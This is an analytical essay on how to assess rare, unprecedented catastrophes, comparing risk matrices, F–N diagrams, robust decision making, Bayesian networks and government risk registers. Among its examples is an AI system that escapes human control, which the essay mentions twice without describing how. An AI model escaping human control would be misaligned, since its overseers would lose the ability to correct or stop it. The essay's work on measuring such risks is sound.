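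The value of a sign depends on how often it appears when nothing bad follows. Suppose the risk of famine is 2% a year, and that grain prices double beforehand in 80% of famine years and in 5% of other years. When prices double, the chance of famine is:

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25%

Three out of four alarms are false, but the government would probably still want to buy extra grain. If the catastrophe's annual risk is 1 in 10,000, an equally accurate sign raises the estimate only to about 1 in 600. The government can then justify a cheap precaution, such as checking its stores, more easily than rationing.

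If a catastrophe has never happened, analysts monitoring a warning sign can count its false alarms in ordinary years but not how often it precedes the catastrophe. A year without the sign is therefore only weak reassurance.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for choices under deep uncertainty. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* defines this as a situation in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. The purpose, according to Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, is to make better decisions rather than better predictions. The procedure has four steps:

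1. The people involved set out their goals, their options, the uncertainties, and a computer model that connects them.
2. Analysts run the model for each option under many different sets of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which each option fails.
4. They revise the options to deal with those failures, and test them again.

In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) compares this to stress testing and says an analysis may include hundreds of thousands of cases. The four futures from the matrix are enough to show the idea. Suppose the government has three options with these 20-year costs, in billions of dollars, including the harm from any famine.

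| Option | Cheap grain | Unstable prices | Expensive grain | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy grain as needed | 0 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| Build large stores now | 10 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Build small stores, and enlarge them if exporters start restricting trade | 3 | 4 | 7 | 18 |

Buying as needed is cheapest, or tied for cheapest, in three of the futures, but in a shortage it costs $46 billion more than the best option. The flexible plan never costs more than $4 billion above the best option, so it is the most robust of the three. The plan depends on a good warning sign, because the government has to notice the restrictions in time.

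Officials could agree on the flexible plan while disagreeing about how likely a shortage is. If the other three futures are equally likely, this plan has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of a shortage is between about 3% and 59%, so an official who believes the chance is 5% and one who believes it is 50% should both choose it.

The choice of futures can still depend on judgements about probability. Large stores may become the most robust option if the analysts add a future in which every harvest abroad fails for five years. If they leave that future out as implausible, they have in effect decided that its probability is too low to matter. The experiment on house prices suggests that people asked for plausible futures will mostly supply probable ones. As with Monte Carlo simulation, extra runs can't make up for anything missing from the model.

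Farber favours a simpler method, known as α-maxmin, for some government decisions. The decision-maker picks a number α between 0 and 1 to express pessimism, and scores each option by its worst and best cases:

Score = α × cost in the worst case + (1 − α) × cost in the best case

The flexible plan has the lowest score, 10.5, when α is 0.5, but large stores have the lowest, 13.2, when α is 0.8. Farber likes the method because politicians and the public can understand it, and because it leaves the value judgement to officials instead of hiding it in technical work. But someone still has to decide which worst case is plausible enough to include.

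### Why priorities still require probabilities

If the chance of a shortage is below 3%, buying grain as needed has the lowest average cost. A government might still pay for the flexible plan as insurance, but it can't insure against every improbable disaster. Beard and colleagues therefore argue that setting priorities among risks requires quantifying them, not just mapping many possible futures.

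Suppose a government can afford either grain stores that would save 100,000 lives in a famine or vaccine factories that would save a million in a pandemic. Each may be a robust response to its own threat. The stores save more lives on average only if the famine is more than ten times as likely as the pandemic, and adding more scenarios won't show whether it is. The same problem arises with research on dangerous viruses, which might help prevent a pandemic or might start one.

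Beard and colleagues are right that the choice requires probabilities, but the dispute between Fouchier and his critics showed that these may not be available. An analyst can make the task easier by calculating the probability at which the decision would change, then asking experts whether the real probability is higher or lower. Suppose three experts put the risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If the threshold is 3%, they all agree that the risk is lower. If it is 1 in 1,000, the first expert says the risk is higher and the other two say it is lower, so the government has to decide whose estimate to act on.

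## Should a rare catastrophe be given a number, a band or a place in a matrix?

An expert who puts the risk of famine at 3 in 10,000 a year could report that number, a band such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", or a cell in a risk matrix, which is a grid of likelihood against consequence. A number may look more certain than it is. A band shows that the estimate is rough, but the reader can't tell whether the expert meant 1 in 9,000 or 1 in 1,100. A cell adds a second band for the harm, so two disasters in the same cell can differ enormously in both likelihood and harm.

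### Arguments over numbers

Koessler and Schuett mildly prefer qualitative techniques but still want people to attempt numerical estimates. Touzet and colleagues make a stronger case for numbers. With them, an analyst can compare one scenario with another, with risks from other industries, or with the benefits of a technology. Breaking a risk into steps and estimating a number for each can show which step most needs a safeguard, and which is so uncertain that it deserves more research. An analyst can also attach a confidence level to a number, which is most useful when there is little evidence.

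In their paper on methodology, Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can be shown to be wrong. An analyst who predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold has to revise her model if the damage stays the same, whereas almost any outcome fits a prediction that the damage will increase "significantly". Regulators can also enforce a numerical limit. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

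The possibility of correcting a number later is a weaker reason to give one for a rare catastrophe, because a year without a disaster is little evidence of whether an estimate of 1 in 10,000 per year is right. An analyst can usually check only parts of the calculation, such as how often a safeguard fails.

Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), raised a different difficulty in a reply to Beard, Rowe and Fox. As GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* summarises it, the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can calculate their probability from past events. Baum also argued that easier methods tend to give worse results. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour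 and ease of use, but thought that researchers could easily improve on both. One reason for optimism is that their original survey found that people who study existential risk often repeat poor estimates when sounder ones already exist, and replacing those poor estimates takes little work.

The dispute over influenza research gives reasons both for and against using numbers. Anyone who saw only Fouchier's estimate, or only the one from Lipsitch and Inglesby, could have been badly misled. But both sides published their calculations, so critics could trace most of the gap to three round numbers. If the two estimates had just been "very low" and "moderate", nobody could have found out why they differed. A number published with its calculations is therefore useful even when nobody should rely on the total.

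### Six levels of treating uncertainty

Analysts must also decide how much of their uncertainty to report. In a 1996 paper that Touzet and colleagues cite, the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguished six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The table applies them to the chemical factory whose tank could release toxic gas over a town of 20,000 people.

| Level | What the analyst reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
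| 0 | The hazard | The tank could release toxic gas |
| 1 | The worst case | A release could kill all 20,000 residents |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | A release could kill 2,000 |
| 3 | A best estimate | A release would probably kill 30 |
| 4 | A probability for each size of disaster | 1 in 5,000 a year for 10 or more deaths, and 1 in 200,000 for 1,000 or more |
| 5 | A range for those probabilities | The chance of 1,000 or more deaths is between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 10,000, depending on which model is right |

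Higher levels take more work, and a low level is often enough. If the factory can replace the gas with a harmless one at no cost, the analyst can stop at level 0. At level 1 the analyst can't choose between hazards, because almost all of them have a terrible worst case. Level 2 depends on somebody's opinion of what is plausible, and level 3 leaves out the tail of unlikely, extreme outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve is at level 4. The analyst reports model uncertainty only at level 5, and for an unprecedented event that may be most of what there is to report.

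### Likelihood bands

Some analysts compromise by using bands that each cover a wide range of probabilities. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal for AI by Wisakanto and others in 2025, with likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude and harm levels that run from marginal to globally catastrophic. The two combine in a matrix with ten levels of risk. To choose a band, the assessor multiplies three probabilities:

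P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system can help design a dangerous virus, a 10% chance that someone then misuses it, and a 0.25% chance that the misuse causes a pandemic. The product is 5 in 100,000, which falls in the band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

A tenfold band may be far too narrow to cover the error in the estimate. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, their product could be 27 times too high or too low. The true figure could then lie anywhere from about 2 in a million to 1.4 in 1,000. That range touches four tenfold bands, and an assessor who wants to show the uncertainty has to name all four. Bands also separate figures that nobody could tell apart, such as 9 in 100,000 and 11 in 100,000, if a boundary falls between them.

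A central estimate with a range around it is better than a band or a place in a matrix, because other people can use it in calculations and sort it into bands afterwards.

### A quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

AI companies usually set thresholds for what a model can do and add safeguards when it reaches one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that this measures a source of risk instead of the risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards help. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack to estimate the harm itself, in dollars a year. Each model has four factors:

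Annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each try an attack five times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The damage is $10 million a year. If AI brings in 20% more groups, doubles the attempts each group makes, raises the success rate to 3% and adds 20% to the damage per success, the total more than quadruples to about $43 million, even though no single factor more than doubles.

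The researchers first used reports on past attacks and reviews by specialists to estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They then linked the factors to AI systems' scores on two standard tests of hacking skill. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much an AI with a given score would change each factor, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. Language models acting as experts supplied estimates for the other scenarios. The researchers put the steps of each attack into a Bayesian network and used Monte Carlo simulation to turn the estimates into a range for the total damage.

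In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and more about harder tasks than easier ones. The language models' estimates of total risk were mostly lower than the human experts' estimates, and they were less uncertain.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions for now. They published the numbers so that experts could see which estimates they disagree with. The work shows fairly well how to build such a model, but it offers little evidence about unprecedented disasters. The researchers had a baseline because cybercriminals attack constantly, whereas an analyst studying an AI system that escapes human control would have none.

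### How a risk matrix merges unlike risks

An organisation makes a risk matrix by dividing likelihood and consequence into three to five bands each and giving every combination a priority. Managers can then quickly compare a flood with a strike. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend matrices to AI companies. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people also favour them when they have little data.

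A matrix can put two very different disasters in the same cell because its outermost bands are open-ended. For example, the lowest likelihood band might be "under 1 in 1,000 a year" and the highest consequence band "over 1,000 deaths".

| | Chance per year | Deaths | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam collapse | 9 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 1.8 |
| Global pandemic | 5 in 10,000 | 2 billion | 1 million |

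The pandemic's average toll is more than 500,000 times as large, but a minister looking at the matrix would see two equal risks.

The risk analyst Anthony Cox began a long dispute in 2008 when he showed that matrices can rank risks wrongly as well as merge them. He found that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. In some cases, a manager would make better decisions by choosing at random. Suppose a matrix has two bands for probability, divided at 50%, and two for deaths, divided at 50. A hazard that is low on both scales gets a low priority, and one that is high on only one scale gets a medium priority.

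| Hazard | Chance | Deaths | Average deaths | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5 | 3.5 | Medium |
| B | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| C | 10% | 65 | 6.5 | Medium |

Hazard B has the highest average toll but the lowest priority. The three hazards lie on a line along which the chance falls by one percentage point for every extra death. Every low-priority hazard on that line has a higher average toll than every medium-priority one, so the matrix ranks each such pair in the wrong order. Such a pattern is plausible because larger disasters are generally rarer.

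The matrix also gives the wrong ranking for someone who cares more about catastrophes than about average deaths. That person might want hazard C to come first, but the matrix puts it level with A.

A matrix's result also depends on how finely the assessor divides the risks, as Koessler and Schuett point out. Suppose there is a 6% chance of a pandemic in the next five years. An assessor who splits this into seven kinds of virus, each with a chance of about 0.9%, turns one fairly likely risk into seven unlikely ones. The assessor can't recover the original rating by adding up the seven cells, because the steps between priorities have no fixed size.

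### Rare events in emergency plans

Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, examined how governments treat rare events. They collected the emergency plans of American states and Canadian provinces, along with nine risk registers, most of them national, and looked for the rarest category of event in each. Of the plans they classified, 48 defined that category with numbers. The table sorts these 48 by the category's upper limit.

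| Upper limit of the rarest category, as a chance per year | Number of plans |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.001% | 4 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 6 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 16 |
| 1% to 10% | 16 |
| Over 10% | 5 |

The bottom two rows contain 21 plans, all from American states. In the Kansas plan, for example, the rarest category covered any event with up to a 10% chance of happening each year, so a flood expected once every 20 years and a disaster expected once every 20,000 would get the same likelihood score.

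Kansas then combined its scores, each from 1 to 4, with this formula:

Risk = 0.45 × probability + 0.30 × severity + 0.15 × warning time + 0.10 × duration

A hailstorm that strikes every year and does little damage scores 4 for probability, 1 for severity, 4 for short warning and 1 for duration, which gives 2.8. A rare disaster that destroys the state without warning scores 1, 4, 4 and 4, which gives 2.65. No event in the rarest category can score above 2.65, however severe it is.

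Mamuji and Etkin object to adding probability and severity, as at least 18 states did, because a frequent event that does no harm still gets a substantial score. The mistake may partly come from a misprint. A well-known textbook defines risk as hazard *times* vulnerability, but a 2005 review of the book printed a plus sign, and later authors copied it.

In the matrix Ohio used, an event with "little to no probability" in the next 100 years could not rank above 2 out of 5, so a nuclear accident that destroyed the state would rank below coastal flooding.

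Multiplying would still be open to Kaplan and Garrick's objection. Mamuji and Etkin point out that a town can carry on indefinitely if it loses 1% of its assets every year, but may never recover from a once-in-a-century disaster that destroys them all, even though the average annual loss is the same. They recommend drawing a curve for the full range of events, and they praise the Dutch national assessment for including error bars and testing how much its results depend on its assumptions.

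### The UK National Risk Register

Britain was among the better performers in that survey, with a rarest category below 0.01% a year, but it has since changed its scale. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. The July 2026 edition covers 95 risks, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which outside experts challenge. Officials then score the scenario's likelihood over the next five years (two for deliberate attacks) and its impact on seven things, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives some of the bands.

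| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each band is about five times as high as the one before, or ten times for cost. This lets officials show very different risks on one page, but the top band for deaths starts at only 1,000. In the 2026 matrix, a pandemic that makes half the population ill shares a cell with a failure of the water supply. If 1 in 100 of those who fell ill died, the pandemic would kill about 340,000 people. If the top band ended at 5,000 deaths and the fivefold steps continued, the government would need six more bands to cover everyone in Britain, or nine to cover everyone in the world.

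The lowest likelihood band is wide too. Its upper limit, a 0.2% chance in five years, is about 1 in 2,500 a year. Earlier guidance for the classified assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), set an entry threshold of about 1 in 100,000 a year. If that threshold still applies, the lowest band covers a fortyfold range, and the assessment excludes anything rarer.

According to the guidance, officials use reasonable worst cases so that they don't compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. That is sensible, but the rule also tells them to discard highly unlikely versions of each risk, which include the catastrophes. Suppose that in the next five years there is a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 100,000 people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 10 million. Each accounts for 10,000 deaths on average. A department that discards the second as too unlikely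 leaves out half of the average toll, and may build hospitals and stockpiles for a pandemic a hundredth the size of the one it discarded. In Paté-Cornell's terms, the severity of a reasonable worst case is a level 2 estimate.

A single scenario can also describe the wrong kind of event. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, and officials assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases that spread through the air. Since COVID-19, the UK government has begun to use several scenarios for some risks. It also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties. The register now shows the uncertainty in each score as lines extending from a dot, which is better than showing only a matrix cell.

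In the register, officials score mainly the effects on Britain, even when the event happens abroad. The 2026 matrix gives a nuclear "miscalculation" between other countries an impact of 4, one step below the water failure. Focusing on Britain is reasonable for a government planning its own emergency services, but it makes the register less useful for studying global catastrophes, because the score would leave out most of the deaths.

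The other choice concerns AI, which the government treats as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy or security, like climate change. Officials assess chronic risks separately, outside the matrix, because they think the usual estimates of probability and impact work poorly for them. Asked in Parliament whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, the minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. This category suits a slow loss of jobs or trust, but not a system that escapes control within days, which would be an emergency by the government's own definition. Officials do have to consider how AI could worsen the emergencies on the list, for example by making cyberattacks faster.

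### Can a better matrix solve the problem?

Koessler and Schuett suggest that an AI company could add a "global" band above "catastrophic", give consequence more weight than likelihood, or replace likelihood with vulnerability.

Adding a band is easy and would separate the dam from the pandemic in the earlier example. But the new top band also has no upper limit, so 10 million deaths and 2 billion might still fall in the same cell. An organisation that wants to tell them apart needs several more bands, defined by numbers.

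Giving consequence more weight would correct the fault in Ohio's matrix. In Koessler and Schuett's example, a risk with global consequences gets the highest priority even if its likelihood is only in the third-highest band, while a major risk in the highest likelihood band gets the second-highest priority. The company still has to decide how unlikely a global disaster can be and still get the highest priority. If a disaster with a 1 in a billion chance qualifies, so will many far-fetched scenarios. The cutoff is a value judgement, and a matrix at least lets other people see it.

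Vulnerability means a weakness that exposes a system to harm. An assessor rates it as high, medium or low, mainly by whether safeguards exist and work, but also by how fast the harm would develop. Koessler and Schuett describe this as an emerging approach to rare and very uncertain risks, and cite the Royal Academy of Engineering's 2023 review as an example. The approach is attractive because a government can count its spare generators and vaccine factories without knowing when it will need them.

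What the assessor gives up is clearer from a formula in Mamuji and Etkin's survey, which American analysts use for attacks on infrastructure:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that the event happens, and vulnerability is the probability that it then does the expected harm. An assessor who leaves out threat in effect treats all threats as equally likely. Humanity is highly vulnerable both to a new virus and to an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, and either could be a global catastrophe, so both would go in the top cell. But asteroids of that size hit Earth roughly once in 100 million years. Vulnerability ratings are good for finding missing safeguards and choosing ones that would help in many disasters, but a government can't use them to decide whether to spend its money on viruses or asteroids.

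### Diagrams of deaths against frequency

A frequency-number (F–N) diagram shows how often (F) an accident kills at least a given number of people (N), without sorting either quantity into bands. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the damage. Both axes are logarithmic, so 10 deaths and 10 million fit on the same chart.

A regulator can draw a limit on the same diagram. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. One way to extend this to other sizes is to keep F × N constant, so that an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times as rare:

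F = 0.01/N

The chemical factory has a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 or more people. The limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000, so the factory passes. A regulator who is especially averse to large disasters could draw a steeper line that requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times as rare.

British operators that meet the limit must also keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". If the risk is above the limit, the operator has to reduce it or stop. If it is far below, regulators ask for little more. In between, the operator must add every safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

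Suppose a new alarm would halve the chance of a factory accident that would kill 1,000 people, saving an average of 0.0025 lives a year. If the regulator values each life at £2 million, the benefit is £5,000 a year. If the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the factory must buy the alarm if it costs up to £50,000 a year. If the accident would kill 10 million people instead of 1,000, that limit would be £500 million a year. Under this rule, the limit keeps rising with the number of deaths, far beyond the top severity category of a matrix. The rule also counts harm to the public whether or not the factory would have to pay for it.

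But both the limit and the spending rule need a probability. At level 5, the factory's analysts could say only that the chance of 1,000 deaths was between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 10,000. The most the factory would have to pay for the alarm is £2,000 a year at the low end and £1 million a year at the high end, where the factory is also over the limit and may have to close.

For larger disasters, the choice of estimate can decide whether a risk falls within the limit. If a laboratory could start a pandemic that kills 10 million people, extending the same line would limit the risk to 1 in a billion a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, 1 in 10,000 for each year a laboratory operates, is 100,000 times that limit, while Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory, less than 1 in 33 billion, is well below it. A regulator would have to decide which calculation to believe before using the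 diagram. Ord and colleagues also showed that the chance of a flaw in a safety argument is usually far greater than 1 in a billion.

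## Do the criteria pick the right techniques?

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the risk matrix and exclude the F–N diagram. A risk matrix can put a dam collapse and a global pandemic in the same cell, while an F–N diagram would place them far apart. If Koessler and Schuett's criteria led to this choice, the criteria may need changing. The table lists the ten techniques they selected, with a verdict on each for rare, society-wide catastrophes of any kind.

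| Technique | Their advice | Their main reasons | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Recommended | Concerns the future; reasons forwards | Keep for widening the range of futures, but not for prediction |
| Fishbone diagram | Recommended | Simple; reasons backwards from the harm | Keep as a quick first step |
| Typologies and taxonomies | Strongly recommended | Organise known risks; help with other techniques | Keep at least two |
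| Causal mapping | Recommended | Interactions, viewpoints, the future | Keep, especially for feedback loops |
| Delphi technique | Strongly recommended | Viewpoints, the future; can give numbers | Keep, and report reasons and disagreements |
| Cross-impact analysis | Encouraged | Interactions, viewpoints, the future; can give numbers | Use when many events interact in pairs |
| Bow tie | Recommended | Simple; concerns controls | Keep, with a fault tree for combined failures |
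| STPA | Encouraged | Concerns controls across a whole system | Keep for whatever somebody controls |
| Checklist | Encouraged | Lets many employees evaluate risks | Use only for frequent decisions |
| Risk matrix | Strongly recommended | Compares and ranks risks | Replace with a curve or a range |

A risk checklist contains questions about a recurring decision, sometimes with a rule such as "if yes, consult a manager". Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote one to help AI researchers judge how a proposed project would affect existential risk. Koessler and Schuett think checklists become more worthwhile as a company grows, because more people make small decisions that add up. But a checklist misses whatever its writers didn't think of, and busy staff may tick the boxes without considering the questions.

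Several of the excluded techniques deserve a place in an assessment of a catastrophe.

| Technique | Their reasons for excluding it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Business impact analysis | Covers only the organisation's own losses | Right to exclude |
| Value at risk | Covers only financial losses; neglects rare events | Right to exclude |
| Expected shortfall | Covers only financial losses | Reinstate, counting deaths |
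| Monte Carlo simulation | Neglects rare events; already part of cross-impact analysis | Reinstate, with importance sampling |
| S-curve | Neglects rare events | Reinstate, on a logarithmic scale |
| FMEA, fault trees, event trees | Made for hardware; perhaps too simple; overlap with other techniques | Reinstate for laboratories, reactors and safeguards |
| Human reliability analysis | Suits routine tasks with data on errors | Right for AI companies in 2023, wrong for virus laboratories |
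| Bayesian network | Similar to cross-impact analysis | Reinstate |
| F–N diagram | Similar to the risk matrix, which covers more than deaths | Reinstate |

### How much of the selection the criteria explain

The appendix to Koessler and Schuett's paper has 35 entries for excluded techniques. Only 15 fail one of the four exclusion criteria: three cover only financial losses, two neglect rare events, two suit routine tasks, and eight come from hardware reliability. Another 13 resemble or form part of something else. The other seven mostly seemed too vague or too simple to Koessler and Schuett.

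Keeping only one technique from each group of similar ones therefore did almost as much to shorten the list as the four exclusion criteria. This rule is sensible, but the result depends on which technique represents each group. The selection kept cross-impact analysis rather than Bayesian networks, and risk matrices rather than F–N diagrams. In both cases, the excluded technique is better at representing the worst outcomes.

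The strength of the recommendations doesn't follow the priority criteria either. Koessler and Schuett say that cross-impact analysis deals with interactions, combines viewpoints and concerns the future, yet they only "encourage" it. They strongly recommend risk matrices and classifications without claiming any of those three advantages for them. The effort a technique takes explains more of the pattern. Cross-impact analysis is complicated, and they advise companies to start with bow ties and keep STPA for complex issues because it takes a long time to learn. The Delphi technique is an exception, because they strongly recommend it even though it can also take months.

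### Inconsistent exclusions

Koessler and Schuett exclude Monte Carlo simulation because it tends to miss rare events. Yet they treat the same weakness as only a limitation of cross-impact analysis, which usually relies on Monte Carlo simulations. If the weakness disqualifies one technique, it should also disqualify the other, although importance sampling can correct it in both.

Fault trees raise a similar difficulty, because Koessler and Schuett themselves point out that a bow tie combines a kind of fault tree with a kind of event tree. Their main complaint about both trees is that the diagrams reduce a catastrophe to straight chains of events, which is also true of the bow tie. The bow tie is also simpler than a fault tree, because it has no AND gates. If a virus escapes only when a glove tears *and* an air filter fails, a fault tree shows that both must happen, while a bow tie has a separate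 path from each cause, as if either were enough.

The risk matrix is the hardest choice to defend. An S-curve includes the whole distribution of losses, even if the rare ones are hard to see, while a matrix discards every difference within a band. Neglect of rare events is therefore a stronger reason to exclude ordinary matrices than to exclude S-curves. Koessler and Schuett prefer matrices to F–N diagrams because a matrix can also cover money, reputation and environmental damage. Although that helps a company compare a lawsuit with a fire, it doesn't help a government compare two disasters that would each kill millions.

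In their defence, they advise companies to use several techniques together, so a causal map can show the interactions that a bow tie leaves out. They were also writing for young companies that might not have been using any of these methods. A familiar technique is a reasonable place for such a company to start because it is easier to adopt, but ease of adoption isn't one of their criteria.

### Two other sets of criteria

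Beard and colleagues examined 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards and rated the methods behind them on four criteria:

- **Rigour:** does the method make good use of the limited evidence, and can researchers easily add more?
- **Uncertainty:** does it show how uncertain the estimate is, and help to correct bias?
- **Accessibility:** does a small research group have the time and skill to use it?
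- **Utility:** will policymakers believe the results and be able to act on them?

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments, such as reasoning from how long humanity has existed | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
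| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts, for example by past performance | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi or IDEA | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

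No method does well on every criterion. The best overall are Bayesian networks, structured elicitation and adapting large models, for example using an existing influenza model to estimate what the 1918 pandemic would do today. All three are difficult for a small group. Bayesian networks rank highly because they handle dependence and uncertainty well in other fields, as in a study of catastrophic floods in China. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used one directly to study existential risk, so the rating is based more on how well they might work there than on experience.

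The ratings are informal, and the paper's conclusions don't always match them. Fault trees score at least as well as expert surveys on all four criteria and better on utility, yet Beard and colleagues name surveys and simple models as the best of the more accessible methods.

The ranking also depends on how much each criterion counts. As a crude test, suppose "very low" scores 0, "low" 1, "medium" 2 and "high" 3, with half points in between. With equal weights, adapting large models comes first with 9 points and Bayesian networks second with 8.5. If accessibility counts three times as much, simple models come first with 12 and one person's opinion second with 11.5. A group that cares mainly about convenience will choose some of the least rigorous methods.

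Tonn and Stiefel compared methods earlier, in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (2013). Their criteria included the effort a method takes, the transparency of its inputs and outputs, its credibility with researchers and policymakers, and its accuracy in other contexts. One method they considered, evidential reasoning, lets an assessor leave some probability unassigned. In an example from Beard and colleagues, evidence about human adaptability might support a 30% chance of surviving the next 1,000 years and a 10% chance of not surviving, with the other 60% left open. Someone else can then add different evidence without adopting the first assessor's overall view.

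Tonn and Stiefel also recommended showing a panel of experts the results of every method before asking for an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues objected that this could make different approaches converge too soon, and that the extra work would discourage researchers. The assessor can avoid much of the early convergence by publishing each method's result separately before the panel meets.

All three papers support using more than one method and give expert judgement a large role. They differ mainly because they had different purposes. Beard and colleagues and Tonn and Stiefel wanted to estimate a probability, so they had no reason to rate bow ties, STPA or checklists, which help people find and maintain safeguards. Koessler and Schuett wanted a company to find its risks, understand them and decide what to do. They also preferred qualitative techniques, which made Bayesian networks less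 attractive to them. An assessor who needs both a list of safeguards and an estimate of the risk should draw on both approaches.

### Further criteria

Evidence that a technique works is more useful for choosing between two techniques for the same task than as a condition for inclusion. Koessler and Schuett report such evidence where they found it but don't require it. They included cross-impact analysis, for example, without finding any empirical study of its accuracy. Strictly requiring evidence would remove most of their list and favour techniques used on frequent events, where testing is easy. The evidence should also match the task. A fishbone diagram makes no forecast, so it should be tested on whether groups that use it find causes that other groups miss.

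Cost already influences the recommendations, so it should be an explicit criterion. Koessler and Schuett suggest comparing the cost of a technique with the value of the information it provides. Suppose a $2 million study has a 10% chance of changing a government's decision, and the better decision would prevent $100 million of harm on average. The study is then worth up to $10 million. An assessor might wrongly reject a technique because it takes six months, when the harm in question is millions of deaths. It makes more sense to use cost and time to decide which techniques to try first.

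Transparency lets critics find mistakes, as they did in the dispute over influenza research. But Koessler and Schuett warn that some bow tie diagrams need strong protection because they would show an attacker where the safeguards are weak. For deliberate threats, the assessor can publish the general method and let outsiders with security clearance check the details.

With most techniques, an assessor who has a stake in the result can influence it in many ways. A company can split a risk into smaller ones before placing them in a matrix, choose friendly experts for a Delphi panel, or assume that a safeguard cuts the risk by a factor of 100. No procedure can prevent all of this, so independent review matters more than the choice of technique. Still, some techniques make manipulation easier to spot. A reviewer can question the factor of 100 in a fault tree because it is written down, but may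 see only the word "unlikely" in a matrix.

A technique's influence on decisions matters, since an assessment that nobody acts on is wasted, but it should count only when choosing between techniques that are about equally sound. Beard and colleagues observe that people respond at least as well to overconfident surveys of a few "experts" as to careful surveys that admit uncertainty, so choosing techniques by influence alone would reward overconfidence.

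### Testing a method when the disaster may never happen

A period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a small probability, and a warning can also prevent the event it describes. If a government reads that there is a 5% chance of a laboratory accident causing a pandemic within ten years and closes the riskiest laboratories, ten years without such a pandemic aren't evidence that the estimate was wrong. Researchers can still test parts of the method that produced the estimate.

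One test that doesn't require waiting for an accident is to have independent teams assess the same plant using the same documents. If one team expects a major release once in 1,000 years and another expects it once in a million, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 30 or more, because no rate is within a factor of 30 of both estimates. The two estimates of the risk from influenza research differ by a factor of more than 10 million, so at least one is wrong by a factor of over 3,000, unless the laboratories really differed in safety, as Fouchier argued.

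Two teams can also estimate how much they have both missed. Suppose the first team finds 40 ways a virus could escape, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If its 30 routes are also half of all the routes, there are 60 in total. The teams have found 50 between them, which leaves about 10 undiscovered. This estimate assumes the teams worked independently and every route was equally easy to find. Some routes are hard for anyone to think of, so the number undiscovered is probably higher.

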